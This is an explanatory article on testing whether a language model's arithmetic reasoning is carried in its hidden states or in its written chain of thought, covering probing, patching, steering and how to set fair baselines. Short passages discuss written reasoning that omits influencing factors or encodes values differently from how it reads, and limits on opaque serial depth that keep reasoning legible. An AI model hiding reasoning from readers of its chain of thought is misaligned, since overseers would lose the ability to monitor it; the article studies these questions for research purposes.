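# Written chain-of-thought as a baseline for testing whether a language model's arithmetic reasoning is carried in its hidden states

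## What it means for reasoning to be carried in activations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It can answer an arithmetic problem directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought* (CoT). On problems that take several operations, models usually get many more answers right when they write the steps. Even so, the model might do the calculation in its *activations*, the internal numbers it computes to produce each piece of text, and the written steps might record that calculation, support it or merely accompany it. Researchers test these possibilities by changing activations and seeing how the answer changes. Interpreting the results requires knowing how a model gets from a question to text, and which of at least four different claims "reasoning in the activations" refers to.

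### From a question to an answer

A model works on *tokens*: words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of *layers*. Each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms the vector at its own position. The vector that the model holds for one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. Write h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update that Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) give in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* is:

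a(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention(h(1…i, l−1))

h(i, l) = a(i, l) + MLP(a(i, l))

Both operations add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so information from an early layer can reach the last one. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and selects a token. It appends that token to the text and runs through the layers again to produce the next one. Each run through all the layers is called a *forward pass*.

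Attention at a new position needs information from all earlier positions, which software stores layer by layer in a *key-value cache* (KV cache). Later tokens draw on the model's earlier work through this cache, but only layers above a given layer can use the states that layer produced (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Full-bandwidth Transformer*). If a sub-result first appears after layer 20, the first 20 layers at every later position cannot access it. Only the token the model has just selected goes back to the bottom of the stack. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of a token at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at about 40,960 bits, although a model need not use the full capacity of either.

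In one problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. Mehrafarin and colleagues gave a model such problems under two instructions, one to reason step by step and the other to give only the final number. Under the first, the model writes something like "16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18". Under the second, it must do both subtractions and the multiplication in one pass through its layers, before the first token of the answer. When the model writes its steps, the "9" is fed back in as an input token, and the model can use all its layers for the multiplication. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, got 8.7% of GSM8K's test questions right when it answered at once and 84.6% when it wrote steps.

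*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines *opaque serial depth* as the longest sequence of dependent operations that a model can run without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. For a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, this is the depth of one forward pass, which grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text. A long enough serial computation must therefore go through written tokens. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the paper's upper bound is 4,490 elementary operations at the maximum text length, far more than two subtractions and a multiplication need. The architecture leaves room for a model to solve Janet's problem without writing out the steps, so a wrong direct answer doesn't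 show that the network is too shallow. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model has learned to solve it this way.

Some newer designs loosen this restriction. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer feeds the top-layer hidden state back to the bottom along with the token. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (September 2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra runs on looped layers. OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Its chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). This account holds for standard transformers such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but it would need revision for a model that loops.

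### Why "in the text or in the activations" is a false choice

A language model computes every written token from hidden states, and on the next pass it turns that token into hidden states again. The "9" in Janet's chain, for example, is computed from activations and then fed back into them. Because the written chain can affect the answer only through hidden states, the question whether a model reasons in its text or in its activations has no good answer if taken literally. It is also unsurprising that changing hidden states can change an answer, since a large enough disturbance to any part of the computation will do that. An experiment has to establish which information is in which states, at what point in the run, and whether the text contains it too.

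Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a more useful description of what the written tokens do. They ask the reader to imagine working on a problem at a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval one may read the board and add a single word. Progress then depends on what the board holds, and a person in that position would put down intermediate results and perhaps private abbreviations, while much of the mental work would never reach the board. A language model generates text under a similar constraint. If S(k) is the token sequence after k passes and M is the model, then

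S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where ⊕ means appending the new token. (Treating M as a fixed function requires counting the random seed used for sampling as part of the call.) On this view the reasoning tokens are the *state* of a computation, in the sense in which a computer program has a state: they hold what the next pass needs in order to continue.

State in this sense need not show how it was produced. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program needs the first five terms to compute the sixth, but those five numbers do not show the rule that produced them. The program could also leave out some terms and recompute them when needed, or store each term with 10 added and subtract 10 before using it. Someone reading the stored numbers would miss steps in the first case and misread values in the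 second. Written chains of thought could in principle also omit steps and encode values differently from how they read.

Studies disagree on how often written reasoning reflects a model's internal computation. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which written reasoning left out factors that had influenced the answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied short symbolic sums in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* and concluded that the written chains reflected the internal computation. The two positions are compatible if faithfulness varies with the task, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human text may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense.

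In State over Tokens, Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information between passes. They set the KV cache aside because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens. This is correct for an undisturbed run, but hidden states can still hold results that the text doesn't show, even though the text determines those states. For example, the string "16 − 3 − 4" determines the number 9 without showing it, and a model may well have computed 9 in its middle layers by the end of that string, where higher layers at later positions can use it. Once an experimenter overwrites a hidden state, the text no longer determines the hidden states. Interventions are informative because the altered values enter the cache, and later tokens then depend on information that rereading the text would not reproduce.

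### Reading and changing hidden states

*Probing* reads hidden states without changing them. It uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recover a value such as an intermediate sum. Kudo and colleagues gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable. Each probe computes Wh + b, where h is the hidden state and W and b are learned, and outputs the digit with the highest score. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 that shared no arithmetic expressions with the training set, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums. They treated the first position where any layer's probe exceeded 90% accuracy as the point at which the model had the value. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the value in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. A failed probe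 may only mean that the model stores the value in a form too complicated for a linear classifier.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run (the *target run*) with one saved from another (the *source run*). Mehrafarin and colleagues let the model write a chain of thought and save the hidden states at every position of it. They then start a direct-answer run on the same question and, at a chosen layer l, make the substitution

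h_target(last position, l) ← h_source(i, l)

where i is some token in the written chain. The layers above l process the substituted vector, and the model generates text from there as usual. Since the question, the model and the direct-answer prompt stay the same, any change in the output comes from the substitution. It can still come about in more than one way. The vector may have supplied a number, or an impulse to begin writing, or it may just have knocked the model off its usual reply.

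*Steering* adds a vector to a hidden state, whereas patching replaces the state. The experimenter picks a direction v and a strength α and sets h to h + αv. A common way to find v is to run the same questions under a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt and take the average difference between the hidden states. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, object that this difference mixes whatever matters for reasoning with formatting and wordiness. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many candidates. They raise one or a few of those features at the first generated token only. Because the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states imperfectly, they add only the difference between the steered and unsteered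 reconstructions to the model's hidden state, which keeps most of the reconstruction error out of the run. A steering direction of this kind is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the number 18 for the question about Janet and 540 for another. This makes steering a natural test of whether making the same change for every question is enough.

### Four claims that share one phrase

When someone writes that a model "reasons in its hidden states", the sentence may mean any of the following.

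(a) One possibility, which Kudo and colleagues test, is that the model works out the answer before it writes any step. Its activations would already contain 18 by the end of Janet's question, and the chain that follows would present that answer.

(b) The model works out each step as it writes it and uses the text as memory. It does the subtraction in its hidden states, writes the result as the token "9", and starts the multiplication from that token. This is the ordinary reading of State over Tokens.

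(c) A hidden state holds a signal to start reasoning, but no result. He et al. treat reasoning this way, as a mode that an instruction to think step by step can switch on, and that changing the hidden states directly might also switch on.

(d) Hidden states hold results that are missing or wrong in the text. For example, the written chain might contain an error and end in 20, while a hidden state along the way still contains the information needed to reach the correct answer, 18. Mehrafarin and colleagues argue for a version of this claim.

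The claims lead to different expectations, but they can be true together. A model might need a start signal and then compute step by step, or it might have the answer in advance only on one-step problems.

| Claim | Direct answer | Written chain | Intervention on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Answer ready before the first step | Nearly as accurate as the written chain | Adds little accuracy; a probe finds the answer before the chain begins | Changes at the question's tokens alter the answer; changes at the written steps do not |
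| (b) Steps computed as written | Fails once a problem needs more steps than the model can manage in one pass | Large gain; each sub-result becomes readable at about the time its step appears | A state from early in the chain cannot supply the final answer at once; a late one may |
| (c) Start signal only | Low, although the model can solve the problem | Large gain, because the prompt sets the steps going | The model begins to write steps; a state from a different question works about as well |
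| (d) Results missing from the text | May be low, if the result is absent from that run or goes unused | Some chains end wrongly although their hidden states hold the right result | The right answer comes at once, without steps, and only from a state belonging to the same question |

Claims (c) and (d) are the pair most often confused, and the outputs that Mehrafarin and colleagues collected after patching show why. On problems like Janet's, some patched runs produced a full worked solution, others wrote only the equations "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and "9 * 2 = 18", and others gave just a number. All three count as recoveries if the last number is right. But a run that writes the equations does the arithmetic in the text after the patch, so the transplanted state may have done no more than prompt the model to start. Runs that wrote out steps also succeeded far more often than runs that gave only a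 number. The success rate is therefore not direct evidence for claim (d), though the claim could still be true, because the state may have carried a plan or a partial result that made the new steps go well.

A written baseline makes it possible to distinguish these readings, since the same accuracy after an intervention could fit any of them. Suppose an intervention raises a model's direct-answer accuracy from 10% to 60%. If the same model reaches 90% by writing steps, the hidden state has replaced some of what writing provides, and the share of the gap between 10% and 90% that the intervention recovered measures how much. If writing steps also gives 60%, the intervention may simply have made the model write steps, as claim (c) predicts. Comparing the number of tokens in each condition would help to show this. If direct-answer accuracy had instead started at 58%, close to the written score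 of 60%, claim (a) would be plausible even before the intervention.

Wang (2026) argues in a position paper, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, that most experiments change more than one of three things at once: the content of the written text, the path of the hidden states, and the amount of serial computation. Asking for a chain of thought, or intervening in a way that leads the model to write, adds both new text and many more forward passes. The extra passes can matter on their own, as shown by tasks where meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the gain from written steps. Wang still judges that the evidence favours hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens, but grants that many of the supporting interventions did not hold the amount of computation equal. That conclusion is broad, because an answer fixed in advance, a bare start signal and a hidden correct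 result would all support it. To tell these apart in Janet's case, one must know what the model prints if told to answer at once, what it prints if allowed to write, and whether "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" appears before the "18" that follows an intervention.

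## Setting up the written baseline and the direct-answer baseline

An experimenter needs two reference accuracies to judge an intervention on hidden states. The *direct-answer baseline* is the same model's accuracy on the same questions when it is told to give only the answer. The *written baseline* is its accuracy and token count when it writes a chain of thought. Five choices determine both baselines: the task, the pair of prompts, the way the model selects tokens, the limit on output length, and the rule for finding the answer in the text. Most of these choices can change a baseline's accuracy by tens of percentage points, even with the same model.

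### The share of the gap recovered

Write D for direct accuracy, C for accuracy with a written chain, and I for accuracy after the intervention. The share of the gap recovered is

share = (I − D) / (C − D)

A share of 0 means the intervention matched the direct-answer baseline, and a share of 1 means it matched the written baseline. The share can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

He and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, the model scored 24.5% when it answered directly, 73.3% when steered under the same direct prompt, and 79.3% with a written chain. Steering therefore achieved (73.3 − 24.5) / (79.3 − 24.5) = 48.8 / 54.8, or 89%, of the accuracy gain from a written chain. This can't show that the calculation took place in hidden states, because the steered model still wrote 83 tokens on average, compared with 17 for direct answers and 234 for written chains.

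The share also carries more error than the accuracies it comes from. With the 1,319 questions of the GSM8K test set, and treating the three accuracies as independent, its standard error here is about 3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 95%. (The three conditions use the same questions, so resampling the questions and recomputing the share each time would be more exact.)

The effect of an error in either baseline depends on the size of the share. A small error e in the written baseline C changes the share by about −share × e / (C − D), while the same error in the direct baseline D changes it by about −(1 − share) × e / (C − D). The written baseline therefore matters much more for a strong intervention. The steering result falls from 89% to 81% if the written baseline is the 84.6% that Mehrafarin and colleagues measured for the same model instead of 79.3%, but rises only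 to 92% if the direct baseline is their 8.7% instead of 24.5%. The direct baseline matters more for a weak intervention. One that reached 30% accuracy would have recovered 10% of the gap with He and colleagues' direct baseline and 30% with the lower one.

### A task with a large gap

Because C − D is the denominator, a small gap makes the share unstable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measured both baselines on 25 tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 76 points on GSM8K (85% with written steps, 9% without) and 65 points on a set of multi-step arithmetic expressions, where the model got 0.4% right without writing steps. On questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the gap was 5 points. A one-point change in the intervention's accuracy therefore moves the share by about 1 point on GSM8K and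 by 20 points on the sports task. The share stops making sense when writing steps lowers accuracy. On film recommendations, accuracy fell from 63% to 53%, so an intervention that raised it to 68% would receive a share of −50%.

A low direct baseline also matters because, if a model already answers most questions correctly without written reasoning, a correct answer after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention supplied anything. Mehrafarin and colleagues chose GSM8K partly because the direct prompt usually fails on it and partly because its answers are open-ended numbers. On a yes-or-no task, an intervention that merely scrambled the model's first choice would turn many wrong answers into right ones, but on GSM8K it would rarely produce the right number.

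### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

Comparing the two baselines isolates the effect of written reasoning only if their prompts are otherwise the same. Mehrafarin and colleagues come close by keeping the question and the opening of the reply fixed and changing only the system instruction, which is given to the model before the conversation. They tell the model either to reason step by step and put its final number after a marker, or to "Answer only with the final numeric result. Do not show steps." The match isn't perfect, because only the first instruction specifies a marker.

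The direct and chain-of-thought prompts differ in more than their instructions about explicit reasoning, although He and colleagues describe that as the only difference. For Llama, the direct prompt describes the model as a helpful assistant and requests the answer "directly without explanations". The chain-of-thought prompt describes it as a logical reasoning assistant, includes a three-part plan (analyse, deduce, finalise) and specifies the form of the closing sentence. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the two prompts also contain opposite switches for a built-in reasoning mode. Some of the difference between the baselines may therefore come from the role, the plan or the answer format.

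Prompt wording probably also explains most of why the same model scores 8.7% in one study and 24.5% in the other. An instruction to leave out explanations still allows an equation, while "Do not show steps" rules it out. The token counts support this explanation. Mehrafarin and Konstas report about one token per direct reply, which is consistent with bare answers. In He and colleagues' study, direct replies on GSM8K averaged 17 tokens with a standard deviation of 34, which suggests many very short replies and a few long ones. If one reply in seven ran to 100 tokens and the others stopped at three, the mean and standard deviation would almost exactly match the reported figures. If the long replies were right 80% of the time and the short ones 8.7% of the time, direct accuracy would be 19%. On these assumptions, written steps in the direct condition would account for about 10 of the 16 points,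 though confirming this would require the individual outputs.

The way the two groups extracted answers is a less likely cause. Mehrafarin and colleagues take the last number in the output. He and colleagues report an "exact match" with the correct answer but do not say how they isolated the answer first. A reply that consists of one number would get the same score under any sensible rule, and comparing the whole output literally would have lowered He and colleagues' score.

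The leak can be much larger. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 prompts on 500 GSM8K questions, including one that asked for only the final answer. With that prompt, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 98 tokens on average and got 88.6% right. The template may have contributed to this, because it specified the format of the *last line* of the response, which suggests that other lines may come before it. GPT-4o mini wrote 6 tokens with the same template, so the instruction alone doesn't determine how a model responds.

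| Study and model | Direct instruction | Mean tokens, direct | Direct accuracy | Written accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrafarin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Only the numeric result, no steps | not given | 8.7% | 84.6% |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | The answer, without explanations | 17 | 24.5% | 79.3% |
| He and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | The answer, without explanations | 12 | 46.7% | 96.1% |
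| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | Only the final answer, on the last line | 98 | 88.6% | 96.2% |

For the 70B model, the written baselines in He et al. and Lee et al. agree to within a tenth of a point, but the direct-answer baselines differ by 42 points. He et al. report a steered accuracy of 88.8% for this model, which closes 85% of the gap between their own direct-answer and written baselines but would close 3% of the gap using Lee et al.'s baselines.

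An experimenter should therefore report the length of the direct replies along with their accuracy, and separately count replies that contain an operator or an intermediate number. Cutting off every direct reply after a few tokens is a poor substitute. It keeps the steps out of the text, but it makes a model that had started to write them look like one that couldn't answer.

### Decoding and software

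Mehrafarin and colleagues use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always selects the most probable token. This removes chance from token selection, so if an answer changes after a patch, the patch probably caused it. With random sampling, some answers change between runs even without a patch, so each condition needs several runs per question. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model for mathematics, gives benchmark scores averaged over 32 samples per problem.

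Even with greedy decoding, results can depend on the software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that changing only the routine that computes attention altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a comparison by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines, the programs that run a model. Researchers often need special code to change a hidden state, so the baselines should run through that same code with the intervention switched off, rather than be run on faster software or copied from another paper.

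### The token limit

Every evaluation caps the number of tokens a model may generate. A direct answer fits under almost any cap, but a written chain of thought may reach the cap before it gets to an answer. A low cap therefore weakens the written baseline without affecting the direct one, which narrows the gap between them and makes the intervention look better.

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, varying only the cap on output tokens. Accuracy was 4.85% at 128 tokens, where 99.1% of the outputs hit the cap. It rose to 51.55% at 256 tokens, 92.04% at 512, and 93.18% at 1,024, where 0.2% of the outputs were still unfinished. A baseline capped at 256 tokens would therefore understate the model's accuracy by about 42 percentage points.

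Models with a separate reasoning mode need more room. In its "thinking" mode, Qwen3-8B writes a long block of reasoning before its reply. With the mode off it still writes ordinary steps, about 150 tokens of them on GSM8K, so "non-thinking" here doesn't mean answering directly. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave both modes a cap of 512 tokens. Non-thinking scored 93.1% and thinking 56.9%. They split the thinking score into finished and unfinished chains:

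accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished chains) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished chains)

where F is the fraction of chains that finish. Only 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were right, against 31.8% of the rest: 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9. The 99.0% is not a forecast of what a higher cap would give, since the chains that finish early probably belong to easier questions. But thinking mode did draw level with non-thinking at a cap of 2,048 tokens, so the low score at 512 came mainly from the cap.

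He and colleagues' results probably include a case of the same problem. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-4B scored 32.8% when answering directly and 18.8% with written chains. Those chains averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12. Chains that ended naturally would be unlikely to have lengths so similar and so close to 512, a common token limit. The paper's appendix gives prompts, models and steering settings but no generation limit, so truncation is an inference, though a strong one. On the same questions, chains averaged 508 tokens for Qwen3-0.6B and 495 for Llama 3.3 70B, and both models also scored below 25%. A model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,573 tokens on GPQA and scored 42.9%, so that run must have had a higher limit. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 537 tokens on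 a logical deduction task, so a limit of 512 can't have applied to every experiment in the paper.

The share is also misleading when C is below D. Steering lowered Qwen3-4B's GPQA accuracy from 32.8% to 27.7%, but the formula gives a recovery of 36% because the numerator and denominator are both negative.

The written chains on GSM8K may also have been cut off by a token limit, and the effect on the results is larger there. Qwen3-4B's chains averaged 421 tokens and scored 61.1%, close to the 460 tokens and 56.9% that Nie and colleagues got from a larger model under a cap of 512. Steering raised Qwen3-4B's score from 34.5% to 60.0%, which closes 96% of the reported gap between direct answers and written chains. If complete chains would have scored 90%, steering closes only 46% of the gap. The worked example with Llama 3.1 8B is more reliable because its chains averaged 234 tokens with a standard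 deviation of 70, so few of them can have come near 512.

Mehrafarin and colleagues capped outputs at 400 tokens, but raised the cap to 800 for their Qwen model's chains so that they would reach an answer. Verma advises raising the cap on a separate set of questions until almost no output hits it and the score has levelled off. Verma also recommends reporting four facts about length with every accuracy: the cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of outputs that hit the cap, and the engine's stopping conditions. On some tasks no practical cap is high enough, which is another reason to use school-level arithmetic. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that failed to finish 43.5% of its chains on competition problems even with 10,000 tokens.

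### Finding the answer in the text

A scoring program has to extract one number from the output to compare with the correct answer. Verma generated one set of GSM8K outputs from Qwen3-8B and scored it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, accepting only a number after the prescribed marker gave 87.87%, and a looser rule that searched for typical phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

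In a hidden-state experiment, the scoring rule can favour one condition. The written prompt often asks for an answer marker, while the direct prompt, from which the intervention starts, often doesn't. A strict rule then marks down correct answers that are in the wrong form after an intervention. A very permissive rule can give credit for wrong answers. The technical report on Limite 1B uses strict, lenient and permissive rules, the last of which accepts the correct value anywhere in the output. On Janet's question, a model that reached the correct answer, 18, as an intermediate value but gave 20 as its final answer would get credit. The report uses all three rules because comparing the scores shows how much of a gain is a change of format.

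The last-number rule works across formats but hides truncation, because an unfinished chain nearly always contains some number. An evaluator who sees many failed extractions should check the token limit before rewriting the rule. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the extraction failure rate from 9.8% to 3.3%, and almost all the failures at the lower limit were truncated outputs.

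### Other written baselines

A full chain of thought adds text, intermediate results and forward passes at once. Four further baselines help separate their effects, and which ones a study needs depends on what its intervention makes the model write.

Interventions tend to produce short outputs. Steered Llama 3.1 8B writes 83 tokens on average, and the same model averages 19 across the 25 tasks with a method that Mehrafarin and Konstas apply. These outputs look efficient next to a 200-token chain, so the written baseline should also include chains of the same length as the intervention's output, to measure how well the model does when simply asked to write 83 tokens, or 19.

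Written chains for arithmetic can be much shorter than usual with little or no loss of accuracy in some models. Lee and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B kept its 96.2% accuracy on GSM8K when told to use only bullet points, which cut its output from 194 tokens to 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.0% with 200 tokens and 96.0% with 66 when told to use only numbers or equations. Some models lost more accuracy when their chains were shortened. GPT-4o mini fell from 94.6% with 292 tokens to 92.0% with 77, and to 86.6% with 62. Steering Llama 3.3 70B gave 88.8% with 53 tokens. None of these prompts produced output that short from that model, so it is still unknown whether a written chain of 53 tokens would be as accurate.

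Lee and colleagues also estimated a minimum chain length. They assume that each question has a *token complexity* for a given model, a length above which the model succeeds and below which it fails, whatever the style of the chain. On GSM8K this threshold predicted success or failure with 94% to 97% accuracy. Averaged over questions, the estimated thresholds ran from 18 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 42 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These averages are a theoretical floor, because reaching them would require knowing in advance how much each question needs, and they include questions that the model can answer with no steps. Still, 19 tokens is within their range, so the model could be using the written arithmetic in an output of that length to reach its answer. The bare equations for Janet's problem, "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and "9 × 2 = 18", are about that long.

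To get a short chain, researchers have to ask the model to be brief rather than cut off a long chain, because a model writing a long solution uses its first tokens on preliminaries. Qwen3-8B scored under 5% with Verma's 128-token cap, though Lee and colleagues' models did well with far fewer tokens. Reasoning models may still need more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model that often failed to finish competition problems reached 95% of its uncapped GSM8K accuracy with 256 tokens of thinking. An overlong chain can also weaken the written baseline. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K error was lowest at an intermediate length.

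In a restatement-only chain, the experimenter asks the model to describe the problem in its own words before answering, without calculating anything. For the Janet problem, it might write that the ducks lay 16 eggs, that she eats three and bakes with four, and that the remaining eggs sell at $2 each. This gives the model extra forward passes and relevant text, but not the number of eggs left, 9. If accuracy rises almost as much as with a full chain, the written results account for little of the gain. Using filler tokens instead removes the relevant text as well. The experimenter needs to check the outputs, because the model may include a subtotal in its restatement.

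**A correct chain pasted into the direct prompt.** The model reads the steps instead of producing them, so the result shows how much the text helps once it exists. This is the natural comparison for patching, which also brings something from a finished chain into a direct run. If pasting the text up to a certain token helps as much as transplanting the hidden state at that token, the state needn't contain anything that the text lacks. The experimenter must leave out the last result, since with "9 × 2 = 18" in the prompt the model only has to copy the answer. Choosing correct chains also requires the answer key, so the score is an upper bound. A second run with the model's own chains, right or wrong, gives a fairer figure.

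Nie and colleagues similarly passed unfinished chains that had hit the cap to a separate non-thinking run, which read them and answered. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, a version of this method with 4,096 tokens for thinking scored 74.0%, against 71.0% for ordinary thinking under the same cap. The method also answered the easier questions without thinking and gave the second run its own token allowance, so rereading the partial chain may not account for all of the gain.

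Some interventions try many positions and layers for each question and count a success if any attempt works. Comparing them with a single written chain is unfair, so the model should get as many sampled chains as the intervention gets attempts, and a question should count as correct if any chain reaches the right answer. Where the intervention must produce a single answer without access to the answer key, the written baseline should too, for instance by taking the most common answer among its chains.

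## How much arithmetic a model does before it writes anything

Llama 3.1 8B gets fewer than one in ten GSM8K questions right when it has to answer without writing any steps. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that under the same restriction it gets 99.8% of sums like 42 + 20 + 15 right. A direct-answer baseline therefore measures how much work a model can do in one pass, which is enough for short sums but rarely for long problems. An intervention has to beat that baseline, and interpreting it also requires knowing where in the network the model does this unaided work.

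### From operands to answer in one pass

Mamidanna and colleagues looked for the least computation that Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model, needs to add and subtract. They restricted the model in three stages. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the hidden state of each token with an average over many problems of the same form that had the same token in the same place. The average state for "42" still identifies 42 as the first of three numbers, but it can't reflect the other two. In the next two layers, they let only the last position read from the others. In the remaining 15 layers, the last position could read only itself and the marker that opens the text. On problems of the form A + B + C, this reduced model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. When they extended the first stage by one layer, accuracy collapsed.

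The reduced model would compute 42 + 20 − 15 as follows. Up to layer 15, the hidden states hold the numbers and signs separately. In layers 16 and 17, attention brings the three numbers and two signs to the last position of the prompt. From layer 18 on, that position receives nothing new, and its feed-forward networks use what it already has to compute 47, which the model produces as a single token. Llama doesn't need to work out 62 at the "20" token and pass it on, though a transformer could do so. The reduced model kept 94.4% of the full model's correct answers on sums of this form but only 71.0% on multiplication, so the account is less complete for multiplication.

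Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in the same model with a different method. Yan ran the model on two three-digit additions and replaced the last position's hidden state in one run with the state from the other. Replacing it at any layer up to 16 never made the model give the other sum's answer, while replacing it at layer 17 or later always did. Switching off attention from layer 18 upward barely reduced accuracy, but switching it off from layer 17 upward made accuracy collapse. If layers are counted from one, layer 17 is the last whose attention matters in both studies.

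A perfect transfer at layer 17 doesn't prove that the state already contains the answer. If the state held only the two operands, the remaining layers would add them in the new run and output the same number. Every patching experiment has this ambiguity, because the patch may carry either the result or the inputs needed to compute it. The transfer was also tested on sums that the model gets right about 99% of the time unaided, which left almost no room for it to improve accuracy.

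Yan also edited single digits of the result. To change a sum of 423 to 453, the edit subtracts a direction that represents "tens digit 2" from the last position's state and adds one for "tens digit 5". Each direction is the average state for sums that have the digit minus the average state for sums that don't. Such edits work after the boundary, but a direction learned from sums in the 400s usually fails on sums with another hundreds digit, so a single fixed direction can't reliably set even one digit of the answer. The direction works again after a rotation that Yan fitted to the new context, but random rotations don't help.

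It is less clear how the last position turns the operands into digits. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace mechanisms inside models, tests the account that models add by the schoolbook method. For 57 + 66, the model would add 7 + 6 = 13, write 3 and carry 1, then add 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 to get 123. The benchmark's initial results placed the carry at the last position in the middle layers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to patterns in the operands and promote matching answers. The accounts may be compatible, since many such neurons together could produce the right carry without any one of them representing it.

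In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, works through expressions with different operations, such as 3 + (6 − 2). To read a hidden state, they copied it into a run on "0 + (0 − 0) =" and noted which number the model printed. That expression contains only zeros, so a 4 or a 7 must come from the copied state. The operands were readable at their own positions until about layer 30. From layer 31, intermediate and final results became readable at the last position, and for some types of expression the intermediate result faded as the final one appeared. The model seems to carry out these steps in successive layers rather than at successive tokens.

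Li and colleagues tested whether the final result depends on the intermediate ones by disabling attention heads in problems of the form (a − b) + (c − d). With all heads active, they could read the two differences in 47% and 36% of cases and the final result in 81%. Disabling 16 heads that feed layer 36 cut the rate for the final result to 26% but did not change the rates for the differences. Disabling 16 heads that feed layer 33 cut the rate for the final result to 27% and the rates for the differences to 35% and 33%. Li and colleagues conclude that the later layers build on the intermediate results. That is plausible, but the rates for the differences fell too little to explain the whole drop in the final result, so the heads that feed layer 33 probably also carry something that the last step uses directly.

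### Shortcuts that depend on how the problem is put

A model can learn to do much longer calculations without writing out the steps if its training problems always have the same layout. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as "a=1+4, d=5−a, c=1+d", followed by a request for c. The training problems had one to five steps and used arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps every value to a single token. The test set left out problems whose opening calculations had appeared in training. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model got 100% right on problems of up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven.

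Patching showed that the model formed each result at the end of its own step, then picked it up in higher layers at the next step. When Lin and colleagues stopped tokens from attending beyond their own step, the model could no longer solve the problems, but accuracy recovered quickly as they widened the window to include the previous step. This small network therefore spread its calculation across token positions, which Llama doesn't need to do for short sums.

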